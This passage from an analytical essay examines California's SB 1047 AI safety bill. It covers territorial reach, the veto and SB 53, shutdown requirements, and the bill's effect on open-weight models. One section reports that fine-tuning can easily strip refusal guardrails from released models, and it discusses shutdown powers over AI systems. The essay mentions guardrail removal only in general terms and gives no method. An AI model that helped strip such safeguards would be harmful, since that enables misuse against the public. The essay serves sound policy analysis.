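Y Combinator also worried that courts could apply the bill to "pedestrian software" such as Google's search algorithm or a social media feed. Wiener replied that Y Combinator's phrase "frontier model" was not a term in the bill. His reply was too literal and not quite correct, since the bill had "Frontier" in its title and created a Frontier Model Division. But the bill's duties applied to covered models, and he was right that the two numerical tests excluded ordinary software. Andreessen Horowitz had some reason to call the bill's definition of artificial intelligence vague. It included any machine-based system that infers from its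 input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings, which might well describe a recommendation algorithm. The bill would still have applied to such an algorithm only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million.

### Would leaving California have helped?

Wiener told Y Combinator in July, Lofgren in August and then OpenAI that the bill would apply to businesses offering services to Californians wherever they had their headquarters. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reported that OpenAI predicted companies would leave the state if the bill passed, which Wiener called a "tired argument".

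Andreessen Horowitz disputed the bill's reach outside California, arguing that a developer could avoid it by leaving the state. The firm wrote that the bill lacked "any nexus between its requirements and the state of California" and did not make doing business there a condition of coverage. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders unless the legislature indicates otherwise.

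The firm had read the text correctly. Of the bill's operative definitions, only the one for critical infrastructure refers to California. Wiener said the bill worked "the same way that California's data privacy laws work", but the state's main privacy law expressly applies to businesses that do business in California. SB 1047 had no similar wording, and Wiener could have added it in any of the summer's amendments.

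The firm's conclusion is less convincing. A court that found no stated link to California could have applied the bill to models offered in the state, not just to companies based there, and the final text told courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill unlawfully burdened interstate commerce, citing *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case that California won. The Court let the state ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all of those pigs elsewhere.

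That decision only partly helps Wiener, because the pork law dealt expressly with sales in California. SB 1047 imposed duties before training began, even though the training might take place in another state and the developer might never offer the model to Californians. Wiener himself said that a company doing no business in California would not be covered, but the bill contained no such limit. A Texas company selling to Californians would have been unwise to assume it was exempt, but it would have had a serious argument in court.

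The two sides also disagreed about whether companies would want to leave California. Wiener wrote that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" and that San Francisco had come "roaring back". Andreessen Horowitz replied that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs that year. It also listed companies that had moved their headquarters or built major sites elsewhere. None of this evidence isolates the effect of regulation. According to the headline of one article the firm cited, Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved to Houston to save costs and recruit talent.

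### The veto and SB 53

Wiener had spent months reassuring startups that the bill covered only the largest models, and Governor Newsom then gave that focus as a main reason for his veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted, and that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

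Wiener answered that the governor faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, but the two complaints are compatible. Size is an imperfect proxy for danger, so a size threshold can miss a small model trained for biological research and cover a large one that mostly drafts emails. The harder problem for Newsom was that covering dangerous small models would have meant regulating some of the startups that opponents wanted to protect. Newsom also wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology, but he didn't mention that the bill provided for yearly updates to its computing thresholds. Those updates could not have extended the bill to cheap models, because its dollar minimums were fixed.

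In 2025 Wiener carried a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold but dropped the test based on the model's cost. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *CalCompute* (2025), proposed that a "large developer" must also have annual revenue of at least $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September legislators had raised the figure to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition, according to the committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

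SB 53's revenue test directly exempts small companies, as Wiener had said SB 1047's $100 million cost test would do. SB 1047 would have covered a startup that spent $150 million of investors' money on one very large model, even if it had no customers. SB 53 would not count that startup as a large developer until its revenue passed $500 million.

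## Would the bill have restricted open-source AI?

Critics gave two reasons why the bill might discourage large companies from releasing open-weight models, and people on both sides often conflated them. The first was that a developer cannot shut down a copy that somebody else has downloaded. The second was that a developer would have had to guard against what strangers did to its model after release. Wiener had a good answer to the first objection, although the bill needed redrafting to match it. He never fully answered the second.

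### Shutting down downloaded copies

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. In his May 20 open letter, Wiener said that this requirement applied only to models "in the possession of the original non-derivative developers" and ended once a developer open-sourced the model. He called it friendlier to open-source developers than to closed ones. That follows from his reading, because a closed developer, which keeps every copy on its own servers, would have to be able to stop them all.

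The bill's text that day was much broader. The bill's spring versions defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every device in the custody, control or possession of "a person". A person could be any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Read literally, the clause required a developer to be able to switch off a copy on a stranger's laptop. A developer could avoid this requirement only by claiming the limited duty exemption, which was for models without hazardous capabilities.

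The California Legislature's June 5 amendments replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models released under a license that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, which describes a standard open license that anyone can accept. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presented this as a response to open-source advocates, who feared that only closed models could comply. The California Chamber of Commerce found the exclusion hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

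The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that complaint in June and rewrote the definition again. It wanted to let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware running a model, without altering the model itself. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

| Text | What a full shutdown had to stop | Did it include copies downloaded by others? |
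|---|---|---|
| April 16 and May 16 | The model and all copies and derivatives on devices held by "a person" | Yes, read literally |
| June 5 | The same, but only on devices held by the original developer or a cluster operator | No, under a standard open license |
| June 20 and July 3 | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | No, because a copy counted as a derivative |
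| Final | Training, and covered models and derivatives the developer controlled | No |

On July 1, Wiener wrote that "we believe the bill has never required" developers to keep the ability to shut down derivatives outside their control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The bill's spring wording did not support "never", and his opponents' objection had a basis in the text. Wiener may well never have intended such a requirement, since he had said much the same in May and changed the text sixteen days later.

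Andreessen Horowitz replied on August 2 that the new definition still applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not", because the limit on control applied only to derivatives. The firm read that line correctly, and the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, reproduced the same wording in its summary of the bill. But the firm overlooked the definition of a derivative, which included an unmodified copy of a covered model. A downloaded copy was therefore a derivative, and the shutdown duty applied to it only if the developer controlled it. Wiener was right about the result, but readers had to combine the two definitions to see why.

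On August 11, Wiener told Lofgren that her August 7 letter "inaccurately describes" the same shutdown provision, and that the bill was "clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. The July 3 text supported him on open releases, but it still had the gap that Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out nine days earlier. The California Legislature's final text closed that gap by adding the words "A covered model controlled by a developer".

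Andreessen Horowitz also argued that every model would need a "kill switch", because a developer could not know before training whether the bill would cover its model. That is hard to believe when a training run costs over $100 million, since the developer would have to plan the computing power and its price in advance. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit kill switches, as they exploit backdoors in encryption. This assumes a switch inside the model, but a developer could have complied by turning off its own servers. The campaign's *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirmed that the bill prescribed no particular method.

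Wiener's letters left out one shutdown power that could have affected downloaded models. The bill's final text would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to be able to shut down the resources of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. This covered resources for both training and running models, so a cloud provider could have cut off a customer running an open-weight model on that scale.

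California lawmakers did not carry the shutdown mandate over to SB 53. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control.

### Guarding against what others do to a model

The bill's text gave more support to the objection about misuse. The June 5 version required a developer to refrain from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use it, "or a derivative model based on it, to cause a critical harm". The June committee amendments made this an outright prohibition. They also required "reasonable safeguards" to prevent the covered model and its derivatives from causing a critical harm. Neither clause was limited to derivatives that the developer controlled.

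The committee extended developers' duties to derivatives partly to close a loophole. Earlier versions counted copies as derivatives and exempted derivatives from most requirements, so a developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed the copy was exempt. For some duties, the committee included only derivatives under the developer's control, but it did not apply that limit to the duties on safeguards and release.

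In *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in Understanding AI, journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded that Meta might be able to comply with the bill only by keeping its models' weights to itself. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but researchers have shown that fine-tuning can easily remove such guardrails. Meta probably cannot stop people who download a model from doing this.

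Meta had trained its largest Llama model with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, too little for the bill to cover it, but Lee thought the next generation could easily exceed the threshold. He expected that if training costs rose above $100 million and Meta could still afford to give its models away, the bill would split the market between strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones.

The Assembly committee reassured the open-source community but had a similar doubt about the fine-tuning rules. It noted that the original developer would remain responsible for a model's safety until someone else fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power used to train it. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. Its remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold.

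Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, made the argument less carefully. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he objected to a duty to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications of, the covered model and all covered model derivatives". He left out "controlled by the developer", which directly followed "derivatives". That duty concerned security before release and did not apply to other people's copies. The clauses on safeguards and release would have supported his case better.

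Even those clauses did not require a developer to prevent every misuse. They referred to "reasonable" safeguards and "unreasonable" risk, and a court might have allowed a developer to argue that its model's benefits outweighed the danger. Understanding AI gave the example of a model that helps some people carry out cyberattacks but helps many more defend against them. Lee was unsure whether that argument would succeed, and he expected cautious corporate lawyers to advise against relying on it. He compared the bill to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would turn a truck into a bomb. The comparison exaggerates the bill's demands, because a manufacturer could show that the risk from any one truck was reasonable without promising that it was zero.

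Some of the bill's supporters accepted that it might stop certain releases. Mowshowitz told Lee that if SB 1047 stopped developers, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

### From "largely protected" to "does nothing to stifle"

In May, Wiener wrote that open source was "largely protected under the bill" and promised to preserve it "in the vast majority of cases". He said people tinkering with open models at home would have no duties under the bill. The developer of a very powerful open model would have to test it and, if the tests found an extremely hazardous capability, install reasonable safeguards before release. This summary was fair, but he did not explain how safeguards could keep working once anyone could modify the model.

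By July Wiener was making a much stronger claim, telling the investors that SB 1047 "does nothing to stifle the power of open source model development". He was replying to the claim that both the kill switch and the safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban", but he discussed only the kill switch. The rest of his answer was about representation for the open-source community: an advisory council on open source, a seat on the board overseeing the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement that the Division seek the community's views.

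Andreessen Horowitz answered that the bill contained "no specific benefits or protections for open-source models". It feared that the advisory council would add to open-source developers' burdens, because courts often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable. The firm was too dismissive, since the limits on the shutdown duty would have protected anyone releasing a model. But it was right that the council and a board seat would not have relieved open-source developers of any duty. In August, legislators enlarged the board from five members to nine but left the open-source community with one seat.

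The campaign site's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* stated the position more accurately than Wiener's July letter. It said developers could open-source a covered model "so long as they conduct safety tests and reasonably determine" that the model lacked "specific, highly hazardous capabilities".

That condition would have been harder for an open-weight developer to meet. In the spring versions, a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The final text still required developers to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company can monitor requests and cut off abusive users if it keeps its model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights. If a developer's tests had found a dangerous capability that it could not permanently remove, the bill might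 have allowed the developer to sell access to the model but not to release the weights.

How soon this would have mattered depended on how quickly models became dangerous, and Wiener gave different impressions to different readers. In May he reassured the AI community that existing models lacked these capabilities and that the next generation would "probably" lack them too. In August, defending the bill's focus on catastrophic harm, he told Lofgren that advanced models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability in building biological weapons". If so, the bill could have begun restricting open releases within a few years. Lofgren had warned that the bill would discourage such releases, but in his reply Wiener discussed open source mainly in relation to the shutdown requirement and did not address the duty to prevent misuse of modified copies.

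### The "materially enabled" test

The August 15 amendments partly answered the objection by changing the definition of critical harm from harm that a model "caused or enabled" to harm that it "caused or materially enabled". The bill's final text also excluded harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin, the co-sponsor's lawyer, said a developer would not be responsible if a bad actor modified its safe model into a highly dangerous one but could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily.

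The campaign's *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. If a terrorist fine-tuned a released model and used it to design a pathogen, the developer could argue that its release made no difference, but only if other available models would have worked as well. The test would therefore have given the least protection to developers of the most capable open-weight models, which critics most feared losing.

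The drafters also softened the ban on release. The June version barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The final text changed "can" to "will", which gave developers more room to argue that a dangerous capability was unlikely to lead to critical harm.

Some of the responsibility had already shifted to large fine-tuners in June. Mowshowitz explained, in a passage MultiState quoted, that once someone had fine-tuned a model heavily enough, it became "their responsibility, not yours". Changing the threshold from 25% to a fixed 3×10^25 FLOP relieved developers of very large models sooner, because that amount is 30% of the computing power used to train a 10^26 FLOP model but only 3% of that used to train a 10^27 FLOP model.

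None of this helped much with the modification that worried Lee, since removing a model's guardrails takes far less computing power than either threshold. In August, legislators added a $10 million floor that protected people who modify models, and Calvin presented it as a further protection for open source. But it did not protect the company that released the original model, which remained responsible for guarding against dangerous changes by people who spent less than $10 million.

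### Should the law regulate development or use?

The amendments did not end the opposition. Lofgren wrote again on August 19, this time to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas. In an August 27 letter, a coalition of opponents gave credit for the amendments but still objected to regulating model development.

Andreessen Horowitz had made that objection. It wrote that technology regulation usually begins when a company offers a product to consumers, whereas SB 1047 applied to developers "even if they never commercialize or sell their AI model publicly". The bill did cover such developers, because its security and shutdown duties began before training. The firm added that federal law already prohibits biological weapons, weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks, and that legislators should penalize bad conduct instead of targeting the technology. The California Chamber of Commerce likewise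 wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable.

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng called it a "fundamental mistake" to regulate AI technology instead of its applications. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses. Rules on applications can be limited to the harmful ones.

Wiener had complained in July that neither investment firm had offered another way to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Pointing to existing criminal law was only a partial answer, because such laws do little to deter an attacker who does not fear punishment, and prosecution comes too late for the victims. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot intervene later, because it cannot recall the copies. Ng proposed a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, standard watermarks for AI output and more safety research. The first two would have addressed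 real harms, but they would not have stopped anyone from using a downloaded model to help build a weapon.
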